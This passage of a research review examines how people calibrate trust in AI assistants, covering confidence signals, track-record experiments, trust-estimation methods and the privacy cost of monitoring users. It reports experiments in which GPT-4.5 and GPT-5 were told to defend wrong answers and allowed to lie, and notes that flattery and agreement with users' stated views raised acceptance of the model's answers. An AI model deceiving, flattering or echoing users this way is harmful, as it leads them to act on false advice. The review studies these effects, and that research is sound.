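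The timing of the estimate can matter too. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500 before it solved them and 0.791 afterwards. An assistant may therefore need to draft its answer before deciding whether to warn the user.

Wrongly rejected advice may be a more promising target than wrongly accepted advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people visual puzzles along with an AI's answer and the probability it gave each option. The AI got 60% of the puzzles right, and the people got 60.5% right. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option had a much higher probability than the next, and had otherwise kept the person's answer.

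The improvement came entirely from accepting more of the AI's right answers, 95.0% instead of 75.8%. People working with the probabilities had corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, and the rule would have corrected only 31.2%. In the earlier example, too, a user who overrules ten random answers loses 2.5 percentage points, far more than she could gain from an ordinary confidence signal. Cohen and colleagues applied the rule to decisions people had already made, so they did not test how people would react to it.

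### From separate decisions to conversation

These experiments all divide the work into separate decisions with a right answer. Pred-RC can predict whether someone will give an image to the AI because there are only two choices, and Modiste can count errors because it learns the correct answer immediately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that long conversations have no such decision points, and that open-ended tasks may have no correct level of reliance. In one of its examples, a user agrees with a model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation. A system that recorded only her final choice would miss the model's influence on her.

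People's behaviour during a conversation may still reveal over-reliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a language model whose replies contained planted misinformation. Those who accepted more of the misinformation often went back to the model's replies throughout the task. The paper suggests using such signs to intervene only when necessary.

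An assistant could use the method when a reply contains a claim that someone can check, such as a date or a legal deadline. It could estimate whether the claim is wrong and whether the user is about to act on it.

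## Whether people can correct their trust without learning the right answer

Srinivasan and Thomason, Dhuliawala and colleagues, and Li and Steyvers all showed participants the correct answer after every question. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) describes a similar test of a language model's confidence figures and gives this feedback as a reason for caution. Participants could quickly work out how reliable the model was, whereas ordinary users may never learn whether it was right.

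If people need to see the right answers to correct their trust, many results from these experiments will hold only where an assistant's advice is soon proved right or wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving people assistants of very different quality, with and without showing them the right answers.

### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

The researchers ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards when the car accelerates. (It moves forwards.) The questions were hard enough that participants in the first experiment got only 49% right.

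Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations, it built a track record by defending the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer.

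In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% switched if the assistant had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The difference between the always-right and always-wrong groups was significant (*p* = 0.005). The 61% figure is high partly because the researchers had picked a question on which the participant felt very unsure. They estimated that about 40% of people would have switched by chance.

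Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the answers. The track record made no difference to how often they switched (90%, 88% and 89%). But so many switched that a better record could hardly have raised the rate.

Experiment 3 removed that problem. Its 420 students discussed a fifth question that they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so every switch was a mistake. The researchers also randomly assigned who saw the answers. Among those who talked to the assistant and saw the answers, 67% switched if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong (*p* < 0.001). Among those who didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 0.35).

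With about 50 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the percentages suggests that the reliable assistant could have had an advantage of up to about ten percentage points without feedback, far less than its 46-point advantage with feedback.

Real assistants are seldom wrong every time, and a person who knew that an adviser always chose the wrong one of two options could choose the other. The more realistic comparison is between an assistant that is always right and one that is right half the time. The difference in switching between these two was not significant in Experiment 1 (*p* = 0.09), but it was in Experiment 4, which used the newer GPT-5. In that experiment, 90% switched after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback, so the only evidence on a mixed record from people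 who didn't see the answers is the near-ceiling result in Experiment 2.

### A bare hint compared with a conversation

Half of the participants in Experiment 3 could not converse with the assistant. They saw only a single line in which "The LLM Assistant" stated one of the two answers without giving reasons, which is close to a simple decision aid. Both groups faced the same kind of questions and the same track records, so this experiment is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between such an aid and an assistant.

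Conversation was much more persuasive. Overall, 42% of people switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint (*p* < 0.001). Yet the track record worked in a similar way for both:

| | Always right | Always wrong | Odds of switching multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, answers shown** | 67% | 21% | 7.6 |
| **Hint, answers shown** | 25% | 6% | 5.2 |
| **Conversation, answers not shown** | 38% | 48% | 0.7 |
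| **Hint, answers not shown** | 19% | 16% | 1.2 |

The last column compares odds, the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. Without feedback, the record had no significant effect on either group. People therefore failed to correct their reliance on either the hint or the conversation, which suggests that not learning the right answers matters more than the kind of machine.

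When people did see the answers, the difference between the record's effects in conversation and with hints depends on the measure. A good record raised switching by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 points with hints. But fewer people followed hints to begin with, and the two effects are much closer in terms of odds. Jones and colleagues planned their main test in terms of odds and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.57). On a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, the record had about twice as much effect in conversation, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.049).

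Results from a simple aid can be a fairly good guide to how much reliability affects whether people follow a new assistant, once a designer has measured how many follow it when it is unreliable. Suppose she knows only the results for hints with feedback and wants to predict how many people will follow a reliable assistant in conversation. If she assumes the same share as for reliable hints, she predicts 25%, far below the true 67%. If she instead measures how many people follow an unreliable assistant, which is 21%, and multiplies the odds by 5.2 as for the hints, she predicts 58%.

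Chen and colleagues' robot model could accommodate such a change. It represents the person's belief that the robot will succeed as *S*(*γθ* + *η*), where *γ* determines how strongly trust affects that belief and *η* sets its general level. A designer might keep the estimate of *γ* from one system and measure *η* again for another. Nobody has tried this with an assistant, and the evidence for it is weak. The 6% in the table represents only about three people, so the figure of 5.2 could easily have been much higher or lower.

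Some of the 25-point gap between conversation and hints may come from how the two sources were labelled and from the hints' lack of reasons, rather than from the exchange itself. The instructions called the source of the hints "an experimental AI assistant" but the conversation partner "an advisor", and the word "experimental" may have put people off. The hints also gave less information than most decision aids, which often show a confidence figure or a reason.

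### Reliance that starts high

In the table-clearing experiments, people often stopped the robot at first and trusted it more as it succeeded. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models instead starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their experiments, when GPT-5 disagreed with people in their first conversation, 83% adopted its answer, although they had been confident in their own. When GPT-5 had a perfect record, 90% adopted its answer on the last question, but the increase was not significant (*p* = 0.22).

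The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is mixed. GPT-5 argued for the truth in most of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones, which made an increase harder to find. In a fairer comparison added afterwards, switching rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record (*p* = 0.04). A good record may therefore still increase switching, even if there is little room for it to rise.

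The high starting point probably comes more from the conversation than from people's prior opinion of language models. At the start of Experiment 3, only about 30% of participants followed a hint that disagreed with them, even though it carried the assistant's name. In conversations with feedback, between 61% and 74% did. If a model counts all reliance as trust, the higher figures would be interpreted as greater trust in the assistant, but people may simply have found the particular argument convincing.

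Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers among 386 adults from an online platform. Some of them played the adviser and had to defend an answer that the researchers chose at random. People adopted GPT-5's answer in 83% of all conversations and the human's in 65%. The gap was wider in the first conversation, where 50% of people switched when a human adviser disagreed with them.

A good record also helped only the language model:

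| | Perfect record | Mixed record |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 90% | 55% |
| **Human adviser** | 51% | 45% |

The two effects differed significantly (*p* = 0.002). Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so give more weight to its past performance. They also suggest that, because the human advisers often knew little about the subject, a muddled explanation may have reduced the trust they gained from a correct answer. One adviser told a participant that helium "makes it defy gravity". The result therefore doesn't show that people would track a language model's record more closely than a knowledgeable human's.

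Research on human advisers found a similar imbalance between gaining and losing trust. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, report that advisers gain a reputation quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

When users start with high trust, trusting too much becomes a bigger problem than trusting too little. The robot started with the water bottles to address people's unwillingness to let it try. That strategy is of little use to an assistant whose users already accept four of its five objections. Such an assistant needs a way to reduce reliance when it is wrong, and the robot evidence for that is weaker.

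### What a track record looks like from inside

The assistants had very different records, but they looked almost the same to participants who weren't shown the right answers. In the first four conversations, each participant discussed two questions she had confidently got right and two she had confidently got wrong. The reliable assistant agreed with her on the first pair and disagreed on the second, while the unreliable one did the reverse. Either way, the assistant agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, always about answers she felt sure of.

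The only remaining clue was the quality of the arguments, and people responded to it. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, among people who never saw the answers, the assistant won 81% of disagreements when it defended the right answer and 48% when it defended a wrong one. This difference disappeared when people got only hints, without discussion (25% and 32%), so it must have come from the discussion and not from the answers' plausibility.

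The persuasive advantage of true claims over false ones depended on what the person already believed. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record could not have influenced the result. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, a true claim was only about one percentage point more persuasive than a false one. At 90% confidence, the difference was 17 points. This advantage therefore offers little protection to someone who consults an assistant because she doesn't know the answer.

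More surprisingly, people who resisted the unreliable assistant's false claims later followed it as readily as others followed the reliable one. The researchers suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was a bad adviser.

The figures suggest an additional explanation. Suppose a participant counts the assistant as right whenever she ends up agreeing with it. With the reliable assistant, she agrees twice from the start and is won over in 81% of the two disagreements, so it seems right in

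(2 + 2 × 0.81) / 4 = 0.91

of conversations. With the unreliable assistant, she also agrees twice from the start, because they share a mistake, and is won over in 48% of the disagreements. It seems right in

(2 + 2 × 0.48) / 4 = 0.74.

The true figures are 100% and 0%, but she experiences 91% and 74%, a difference of less than one answer over four conversations. Persuasion makes errors look like successes, which is a bigger problem than in the earlier calculation, where the user only failed to notice some of them.

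Participants judged the assistants' reliability a little more accurately than their behaviour suggested. In Experiment 2, they rated how often the assistant had said something wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without having seen the correct answers, they gave the reliable assistant 3.0 and the unreliable one 4.0, a significant difference, yet about nine in ten followed each of them. In Experiment 1, which provided feedback, people gave the always-wrong assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice on the last question.

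Someone had instructed the assistant to mislead people, but even those who had seen it fail four times thought this was about as likely as honest mistakes.

### How far lying assistants resemble ordinary ones

An ordinary assistant tries to give the right answer, and nobody has told it to keep defending a wrong one, so it may admit doubt or give way when the user objects. Jones and colleagues found that in the few conversations where a language model abandoned its assigned answer, its success in disagreements fell from 71% to 8%. GPT-4.5 sometimes did so, but GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. The experiments therefore probably overstate how persuasive an honest assistant's errors are.

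They may also understate how hard those errors are to detect. In these conversations, false arguments contained less mathematics and fewer appeals to scientific principles than true ones, and they more often began by conceding that the user had a point. An assistant that gives a wrong answer as its best answer, rather than deliberately arguing for a falsehood, might argue for it exactly as it argues for the truth. If people can't tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong, they are unlikely to tell one that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time.

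Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants. When the model complimented a participant in its first message, the odds that she would adopt its answer were about two and a half times as high as when it did not. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the model may partly have been flattering people who were already inclined to agree. If flattery does cause people to adopt the model's answer, it increases their reliance without giving them any evidence about the advice.

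Participants in the first three experiments were students who earned nothing for being right and talked to the assistant for only a few minutes. Someone who has used an assistant for a year and would lose money by following bad advice has more opportunity and more reason to judge it well. Older research on advice suggests how they might do so.

### Judging an adviser by agreement

People can sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without learning the right answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) showed 46 people two boxes of dots for less than a fifth of a second and asked which held more. Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence, then heard the recorded voice of one of four simulated advisers and could revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half of the participants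 heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers had significantly more influence (*p* = 0.01). Participants also gave these advisers higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.07).

Pescetelli and Yeung explain this through agreement. Suppose that a person is right with probability *a* and her adviser with probability *b*, and that they make their mistakes independently. On a question with two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

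*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If she is right more than half the time, a better adviser will agree with her more often. She can therefore use agreement as a substitute for the missing answers, but its value depends on how much she knows herself:

| Her own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 50% |
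| **60%** | 58% | 52% |
| **70%** | 66% | 54% |
| **90%** | 82% | 58% |

A person who is guessing learns nothing about an assistant's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues' participants were nearly guessing, since they had answered only about half of the questions correctly. The researchers also made every assistant agree with participants half the time, so the rate of agreement could not help participants tell which assistants were more accurate. Their results are therefore compatible with the older ones.

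People can learn more from an adviser's agreement if they take into account how confident they are in their own answers. Someone who is certain of her answer has good reason to trust an adviser less for contradicting it, but she learns little from a disagreement about a guess. By giving more weight to the answers she is sure of, she can even discover that an adviser is better than she is, which she could never do by just counting how often they agree. This works only if her confidence is a useful guide to whether she is right. It hardly was on Jones and colleagues' questions, where 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

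Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people judge a machine in a similar way. When participants knew nothing about a decision aid's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on cases where they were confident. The effect changed once they learned the aid's overall accuracy. The heuristic seems to apply to simple aids as well as human advisers, and there is no obvious reason why it would not apply to assistants too.

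Agreement is a misleading sign of accuracy when the adviser shares the user's mistakes. In a second experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant 60% of the time. Another agreed 80% of the time but was right 60% of the time, partly because it tended to repeat the participant's errors. Without feedback, people's trust ratings followed agreement (*p* < 0.001) and showed no sign of following accuracy. Accuracy did have a small effect, at the edge of statistical significance, on how far people changed their answers.

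This is a serious problem for assistants, which often agree with what a user already thinks. Jones and colleagues list agreeableness among the features that could produce unfounded trust. An assistant that adapts its answer to a user's opinion is most likely to agree with her when she has stated that opinion first, and its agreement is then not evidence that either of them is right.

The number of encounters also matters. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), participants got to know two simulated advisers and then chose which one to consult. Some participants judged dots, and others judged whether a historical event had happened before or after a given date. The dates task had versions with and without feedback.

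| Task | Encounters with each adviser | Choices of the more accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **Dots, no feedback** | 60 | 57% |
| **Dates, no feedback** | 15 | 45% |
| **Dates, with feedback** | 15 | 67% |

The first and last figures differ significantly from an even split, but the middle one does not. Fifteen encounters were enough only for people who learned the right answers.

The rates of agreement explain why. In the dots task, the better adviser agreed with participants about 63% of the time and the worse one 54% of the time. Someone who counted perfectly and chose the adviser who had agreed more often would pick the better one about 83% of the time after 60 encounters with each. In the dates task, people knew less, so the rates were closer, at 55% and 52%. After 15 encounters, the same person would choose correctly about 58% of the time, barely better than chance. Jones and colleagues'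 participants had even fewer encounters, with only four conversations before the one that counted.

When Jaquiery and Yeung made people choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, those without feedback split about evenly, and individuals had strong preferences in both directions. With feedback, people chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

People might correct their trust faster when advice contains more information. Participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's research estimated the years of historical events and received a best guess and a range as advice. As Jones and colleagues recount, people could recognize poor advisers without feedback, perhaps because a very wide range signals doubt and a wildly wrong year, such as 1450 for the American constitution, signals ignorance. An answer of just "before" or "after" could come from a good or a poor adviser. A conversation contains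 many more such clues, but an assistant can also explain a strange answer in a way that makes it seem reasonable.

A regular user has far more than 60 encounters with her assistant, and she might judge it quite accurately on subjects she knows well. That judgement will not help her much on subjects she doesn't know, unless the assistant is about equally good at both.

She could instead rely on someone who knows how often the system is right. The drone pilots received no answers either, but the software that warned them had information about when they were better at the task than the drone. For an assistant, overall accuracy figures like those that changed people's reliance in Lu and Yin's experiments could serve the same purpose on topics where its developer can test it.

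### How people check answers in daily life

Outside a laboratory, users can easily check an assistant's answer about a train time or a tax deadline, and each check gives them some of the feedback that Jones and colleagues withheld. How much this helps depends on how often people check and which answers they check.

People don't seem to check AI output often. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite an international study in which 66% of employees relied on language models' output without verifying it, and a survey in which fewer than a third of users (27% in Germany) regularly checked AI-generated content.

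In the winter of 2024 to 2025, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, using mostly open-ended questions. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, a false but plausible statement by the model. Another 14% were unsure. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

Most people who had noticed a hallucination said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content, such as an answer that contradicted itself. About 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Both methods depend on the error looking wrong to the user.

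When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of participants said it had not changed, 20% reported a small decrease and 31% a large one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation rather than losing it across the board. About one in nine described doing this deliberately, trusting the model with everyday questions and doubting it on important ones. One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%".

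This is sensible, but it doesn't calibrate trust to reliability. The participant is describing how much an error would matter, and a model doesn't become more accurate because the question is trivial. A person could follow this rule perfectly without knowing how often her assistant is wrong. The survey also can't show whether those who lost trust were using worse models or had noticed more errors, because it collected only people's own accounts.

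Several people seem to have lost trust after reading an example of a hallucination in the questionnaire. One, who had used the model to summarize many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust". Her past summaries had not changed, and she had used the model repeatedly without becoming suspicious. Her trust fell when she saw one error that somebody else had confirmed. Similarly, in the experiments, people who resisted false claims relied less on the assistant only after the screen showed that it had been wrong.

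A single striking error can also lower trust too much, since it shows that errors happen but not how often. A user who checks only suspicious answers won't learn the error rate either.

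## Whether an assistant can tell how much its user trusts it

A user who checks an assistant's answer in a search engine learns something about the assistant, but the assistant gets no sign that she checked. It may never receive any sign of whether she used the answer or ignored it. This is a problem for trust adaptation because a system has to estimate a user's trust before it can correct it.

### What behaviour reveals

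Robots get better evidence of trust because their tasks require people to make visible choices. The table-clearing robot could detect whether the person stopped its arm, and Okamura and Yamada's drone software recorded each choice between automatic and manual inspection. A driver who takes over from a self-driving car gives a similar signal. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) suggests that a robot could also monitor whether people double-check its work.

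Such behaviour reveals trust only if trusting and distrusting people would act differently. Chen and colleagues' equations show how much this matters. Suppose a person thinks the robot has either a 90% or a 50% chance of success, and the robot starts by treating these two beliefs as equally likely. If she lets it reach for the wine glass, the higher belief becomes much more probable, because people who hold it stay put 86% of the time and people with the lower belief only 5%. The probability that she holds the higher belief rises from 50% to

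0.86 / (0.86 + 0.05) = 0.95.

If she lets it take a water bottle instead, the probability rises only to

0.71 / (0.71 + 0.62) = 0.53.

Dropping a bottle does no harm, so even people who distrust the robot usually let it try, and their letting it try is weak evidence of trust. An assistant's evidence is often just as weak, because a user may close the window without replying whether they believe an answer or dismiss it.

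*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 replies that people sent to chatbots in real conversations. When the chatbot had said something that could be checked, people moved on without questioning it in 71.3% of replies. The researchers call this "accepting", but the label also covers people who checked the answer elsewhere, because the records don't include clicks on sources or searches in other windows. The analysis also had to leave out answers that got no reply.

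*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) illustrates what a chat log can miss. People used an AI to answer questions about videos. With short videos, when the AI was helpful, 7.9% asked it and then checked the video, compared with 15.7% when it was deceiving them. With long videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. The researchers could see the change because they recorded what people watched as well as what they asked.

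### Five ways to estimate trust

The interventions that Srinivasan and Thomason tested used ratings that people gave after every question. The researchers also tried to estimate those ratings from the history of each session, using five methods:

- **Recent accuracy** is the share of the AI's last five answers that were right.
- **Ability gap** is the AI's accuracy so far minus the accuracy of the user's own first answers.
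- **Running score** rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong, with recent answers counting more.
- **Confidence-weighted score** works the same way, but answers count more when the AI was more confident.
- **Trained model** is a linear regression that predicts how much trust changes after each question.

The running score starts at 0 and can range from −1 to 1. After each answer, the new score is

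*r* × (1 if right, −1 if wrong) + (1 − *r*) × old score,

where *r* sets how much the latest answer counts. If *r* is 0.2 and the score is 0.5, a right answer raises it to 0.6 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.2.

Srinivasan and Thomason used 1,350 interactions from 45 sessions to train the regression and choose *r*, then tested all five methods on 900 interactions from 30 other sessions:

| Method | Correlation with trust ratings | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
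|---|---|---|---|
| **Recent accuracy** | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| **Ability gap** | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| **Running score** | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **Confidence-weighted score** | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| **Trained model** | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

F1 measures how well a method detects moments of high or low trust, and a perfect score is 1. The best correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings.

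An ordinary assistant would struggle to match even these results, because the first four methods require knowing whether each answer was right, which an assistant often never learns. Three of them also use no information about the user. Two people who saw the same right and wrong answers would get the same recent accuracy and the same two running scores, even if one accepted all the advice and the other rejected it. Methods that use people's reactions might do better, and Srinivasan and Thomason suggest trying richer information about the interaction.

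### The cost of wrong estimates

F1 combines precision, the share of a system's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it detects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When F1 is 0.5, there are two errors, either false alarms or missed cases, for every correct detection. Srinivasan and Thomason don't report precision, recall or how often trust was high, so the number of false alarms depends on further assumptions. Suppose trust is high at 20 of every 100 moments, and the system shows a warning whenever it detects high trust. Each of these systems would have an F1 of 0.5:

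| System | Warnings | Trust really high | False alarms | High trust missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 8 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| **Balanced** | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Eager** | 44 | 16 | 28 | 4 |

The balanced system sends half of its warnings to people whose trust isn't high. The eager system catches most cases of high trust, but it also gives a needless warning at 28 of the 80 other moments. The cautious system gives few needless warnings, but it misses about two-thirds of the cases of high trust.

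A system might reach an F1 of 0.5 without estimating trust at all. If trust were high a third of the time, a system that always showed a warning would have a precision of one-third, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. Readers cannot tell whether the five methods beat this rule without knowing how often trust was high.

Even when the system correctly detects high trust, the user may not need a warning, because the assistant's answer may be right. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the trust estimate, about 19 of the balanced system's 20 warnings will accompany right answers. With the simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, about 14 of the 20 would.

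Mistaking high trust for low trust could do more damage. In two of Srinivasan and Thomason's three task versions, constant supporting explanations reduced reliance errors among people with low trust, but not across all disagreements. The researchers take this as a sign that people with higher trust relied too much on the explanations. A system that mistakenly offered a trusting user such an explanation could therefore increase over-reliance. The researchers did not test interventions triggered by estimated trust, so how errors in those estimates would affect people's decisions is unknown.

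### Signs in questions, copying and editing

An assistant can also use evidence from the conversation. A user who writes "Are you sure?" is visibly checking an answer, and software can recognize such replies fairly well. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label replies, and a human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels. The review did not measure how many checking or challenging replies the model missed.

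Trust is harder to infer from these replies because users' questions depend partly on the task. Among longer conversations, users questioned at least about 70% of the answers in 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task.

Questions are also better evidence about the whole conversation than about a particular moment. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but mainly because some conversations contain more questioning throughout. Within a single conversation, the difference was between about −3 and 8 points, depending on the method. An adaptive system needs to notice when a user's trust changes, and a question may be poor evidence of that.

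A user can even object to an answer just before over-relying on it. In one task in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, while a language model defended a wrong ranking. Nine people with high over-reliance hesitated, wrote a follow-up question and then accepted the model's answer. Their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant discussed a disagreement with the model until "it convinced me". Software that treated these objections as signs of low trust might have responded with more arguments for the wrong ranking.

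Copying and editing also give clues. When the same participants planned a trip, those who relied too much typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied less did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. However, each person had only one over-reliance score per task, so these patterns distinguish between people but don't show when someone's reliance changed. The 15-minute limit may also have encouraged copying. The researchers say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

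Editing records can reveal extreme delegation much more clearly. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) compared the size and timing of edits in 1,447 writing sessions and 219 programming records with those in simulated sessions, in which a person pasted in almost all of the work and then edited it lightly. Their classifier identified the simulated delegation with an F1 of at least 0.997, and misclassified only one real writing session and one real programming record as delegation. It was much worse at distinguishing ordinary AI use from work with little or no AI help, which it identified with an F1 of about 0.6.

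The near-perfect result partly reflects how the researchers designed the simulation. Real people could also accept bad suggestions one sentence at a time, which would look like ordinary collaboration. Writers kept 92.8% of the characters the AI inserted, while programmers kept 13.7% of accepted code suggestions intact. Davalos and Zhang suggest programmers may look more closely because they can run the code to see whether it works. But the writers had chosen short suggestions and often paused after accepting them, so keeping the text may have been sensible.

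Researchers can also disagree about what these records mean. For *RelianceScope* (2026), researchers classified students' chatbot messages and code edits. After four rounds of practice and discussion, they agreed 83.6% of the time on how students had asked for help, but only 71.6% on how they had used the responses.

A user's voice may add some information about trust. In *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2020) used recordings to identify which type of voice assistant people had been using, with up to 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the type of assistant is only a stand-in for trust, and *Trust-UBA* (2020) reports that expert listeners agreed very little when they judged trust from speech alone.

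### Asking a language model to judge trust

Srinivasan and Thomason suggest training or prompting language models to estimate trust from the conversation. A direct test would compare a model's estimates with its own user's trust ratings, turn by turn, but there seems to be no published study of this kind.

Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, gave language models an easier task, which was to judge how much a professor and a prospective PhD student trusted each other in scripted conversations. GPT-4o sensibly described trust as growing when the student acted on the professor's advice and as strained after he missed a deadline, but it also made up a piece of the professor's advice. Because the people were fictional, the researchers could not compare the model's judgements with anyone's actual trust. The scripts also made changes in trust much more obvious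 than they may be when a user asks for a recipe or a summary.

*TrustMI* (2026) and *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) examine how models trust people, and *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) examines trust between models. None of the three shows that a model can recognize how much a person trusts it.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

Even a perfect estimate of someone's trust rating would only partly predict what she does, since Patton and Wickens found that trust and dependence correlate weakly across people. Suppose ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with whether people follow advice. If an estimate predicts behaviour only through its link with the ratings, the best of the five methods would have a correlation with behaviour of just

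0.51 × 0.3 = 0.15.

Software can avoid this problem by predicting behaviour directly, as Fukuchi and Yamada's Pred-RC did, but Pred-RC had a record of earlier choices to learn from. An assistant built into a word processor or code editor could collect a similar record, because it can detect which of its suggestions remain in the document. An assistant in a separate chat window usually can't detect whether the user kept its suggestions.

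That record would still be ambiguous. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may agree with an AI because she had already reached the same conclusion. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that users may accept the general direction of a reply while doubting particular claims. The paper proposes measuring how much of the AI's output a user adopts, for example by counting words or suggestions, and tracking whether users click on sources. These measures could show how much of an answer someone kept and whether she opened the sources, but not why she kept it.

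### The privacy cost of closer observation

Collecting better evidence of trust requires monitoring people more closely. The participants who planned trips and ranked survival items had to install a browser extension that recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying and switches between windows. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature of 40 people as they read health information. Even with these sensors, software distinguished high from low trust ratings with only 73% accuracy. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes a system that predicts trust from images of people's faces and the electrical activity of their skin in the six seconds before a decision.

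Davalos and Zhang's method is less intrusive because it needs only the size and timing of edits, not the text, and it can work with records taken every 45 seconds. They still want schools to tell students what the software logs and let them see the same timeline as their teachers. They say a flag should start a conversation and never count as proof of misconduct. They also call for checks on how often the software wrongly flags different groups, because pauses vary between people writing in their first and second languages. An assistant that treated every long pause as doubt could misjudge users for the same reason.

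Srinivasan and Thomason likewise encourage developers to tell users when an AI is modelling their trust. If the assistant also showed its estimate, the user could correct it.

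## Whether explanations, warnings and stated uncertainty still correct reliance

Estimating a user's trust, however accurately, helps only if the assistant can then shift her reliance in the right direction. A short written warning improved reliance among drone pilots, and counter-explanations and pauses did so among people choosing between two answers. An assistant has to do the same within paragraphs of fluent text.

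Researchers have tried to correct reliance with hedged wording, confidence figures, explanations, links to sources, and displays of a model's reasoning or internal activity. None of the experiments described here adapted these measures to the user's trust. Everyone in a group received the same treatment or received it at random moments, so the experiments test the measures themselves without testing whether adapting them to trust helps.

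An action that makes people doubt an assistant usually costs some right answers as well as preventing some mistakes. Suppose it lowers the share of wrong answers that people follow by *g* percentage points, and the share of right answers that they follow by *l* points. On a yes-or-no question, someone who rejects a wrong answer ends up right, and someone who rejects a right answer ends up wrong. If the assistant is right with probability *a*, the action improves accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*g* is greater than *al*, or

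*a* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

If the action reduces reliance on correct and incorrect answers by the same amount, it helps only when the assistant is wrong more than half the time. If it reduces reliance only on incorrect answers, *l* is zero and the action helps at any accuracy below 100%.

### Hedged answers

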